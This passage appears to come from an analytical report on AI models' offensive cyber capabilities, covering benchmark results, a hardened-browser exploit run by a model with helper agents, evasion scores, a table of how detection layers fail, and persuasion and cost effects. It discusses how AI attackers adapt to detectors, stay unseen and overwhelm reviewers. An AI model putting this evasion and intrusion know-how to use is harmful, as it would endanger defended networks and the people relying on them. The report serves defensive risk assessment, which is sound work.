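- On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra got the full score even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because in one task the model remembered a different published flaw and used that.
- On a version with newer flaws, which the model couldn't have seen in training, it still did much better than Sol and used two zero-days along the way.
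- On SRE-Bench, Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 compiled programs within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.
- On 22 targets like those that keep OpenAI's own systems isolated, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1.

The card's account of cyber capabilities includes only one evasion score, Irregular's 52%. Astra therefore crossed OpenAI's highest threshold with almost no measured change in evasion. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already observed in 2025 that tests of AI hacking often overlook evasion and persistence, the ability to keep long-term access to a system.

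OpenAI and Irregular also got different results on hardened targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and did not guide its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary account. Irregular's tests had no internet access and probably far fewer resources, so Astra's failures in those tests don't show a firm limit on what it can do.

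Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute regards the Zero Energy result as support for the Critical rating, particularly the condition about new kinds of attack on hardened targets. That seems fair given the condition's wording, but it leaves open how the models would do against a hardened target with people watching it.

### Four layers and five levels

The table arranges the evidence so far by what the attacker can do. "Field" means the effect has appeared in real attacks or products, "tests" means researchers have measured it, and "inferred" means it follows from how the layer works.

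| The attacker can | Signatures | Learned classifiers | Behavioural and anomaly detection | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write variants | Hashes fail (field) | Some malware scores lower (tests) | Little change (field) | Little change (inferred) |
| Adapt to a detector | Often fail (tests) | Often fail (tests) | Weaker (tests) | Analysts see fewer alerts (inferred) |
| Find new flaws | No signature for the exploit (field) | Often no file to score (inferred) | Later steps remain visible (field), one-step attacks may not (inferred) | Reviewers had missed the flaw before release (tests) |
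| Run a whole intrusion | Little to match when the intruder uses stolen passwords (field) | Little to score, for the same reason (field) | Detects it, often late (field) | Often too slow to stop it (field) |
| Do so unseen on a defended network | No alarm (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) | No alarm (inferred) | Nothing to review (inferred) |

Signatures weaken at the lowest capability level, as FunkSec's rapid changes to its malware showed in January 2025. Hashes in particular stop working there, but a good rule for the whole malware family still works.

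The first two entries for classifiers are less certain than they look, because the scanners in *LLMalMorph* and the products in *BypassGym* also used other kinds of checks. Separate studies of classifiers support the second entry more directly, since adaptive attackers evaded some classifiers more than 90% of the time.

Behavioural detection stays effective at higher capability levels than the other layers. In the field it kept working against rewritten malware, though only 12 samples support that, and it also caught AI agents while they were carrying out entire intrusions. At the fourth level it leaves defenders less time to respond, as in the Hugging Face breach, so a company that can contain an intruder automatically gets more from the same detector than one that waits for an analyst.

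The Hugging Face case is also the best field evidence that AI has reached the fourth level. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen treats it in a report as the moment when a model completed a full attack in the real world. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 still relied on people for the main decisions.

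The last row is true almost by definition, because an intruder who stays unseen has raised no alarm. It is uncertain whether any AI model can stay unseen. Astra's 52% on short tasks suggests partial ability, and Alias Robotics' attackers sometimes succeeded with a defender present, though that doesn't mean they went unseen. There is no public case of a model finishing a whole intrusion unnoticed on a well-defended network, but such a case would be the least likely to become public, so its absence is only modestly reassuring.

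Models don't reach the five levels in a fixed order. Lightweight models can already adapt a program to a security product, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which finds zero-days, never got through Zero Energy. Attackers can also combine models. RAND saw one AI model build on another's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. If a firm only partly cleans up after one weak attacker, another weak attacker could therefore complete the intrusion, even if neither could have done it alone.

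How much a layer protects a particular firm also depends on who attacks it. Suppose signatures catch 80% of attacks that reuse old malware and 5% of attacks by someone who can find new flaws. If 90% of attacks reuse old malware, signatures catch 72.5% overall. If AI makes the two kinds equally common, signatures catch 42.5%, even though they work as well as before against each kind. A firm that still faces mostly old malware would lose a great deal of protection by switching its scanner off.

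### Persuasion and volume

The human-review column describes how review weakens as attackers get better at hacking. Reviewers can also fail because an attacker persuades them or sends them too much to review, and a model can do either without being good at hacking.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that no model before Mythos Preview had completed. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, it raised about three times as much extra money per conversation as professional canvassers. In 2024, well before any model could take over a simulated company, models were already writing phishing emails that about half of recipients clicked on. A firm that waits for models to reach a cyber threshold before it strengthens its payment checks will therefore probably be too late.

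Chen and colleagues found that persuasiveness also varies between models near the frontier. An attacker will pick the most persuasive one available, and a ranking of models by hacking skill would be a poor way to predict which one that is.

The volume of attacks depends mainly on cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so the test shows no difference in skill between them. But Thesis9 gives a median cost per solution of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 would pay for about 23 such intrusions with the older model and about 60 with the newer one. A security team would face more than twice as many attacks from an attacker with the same budget.

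Less capable models can create more work for reviewers, as they did when curl received many mistaken bug reports. A better model that tests its findings before reporting them would spare projects some of that work, but an attacker who wants to waste reviewers' time can keep using a worse model or instruct a better one not to test its findings.
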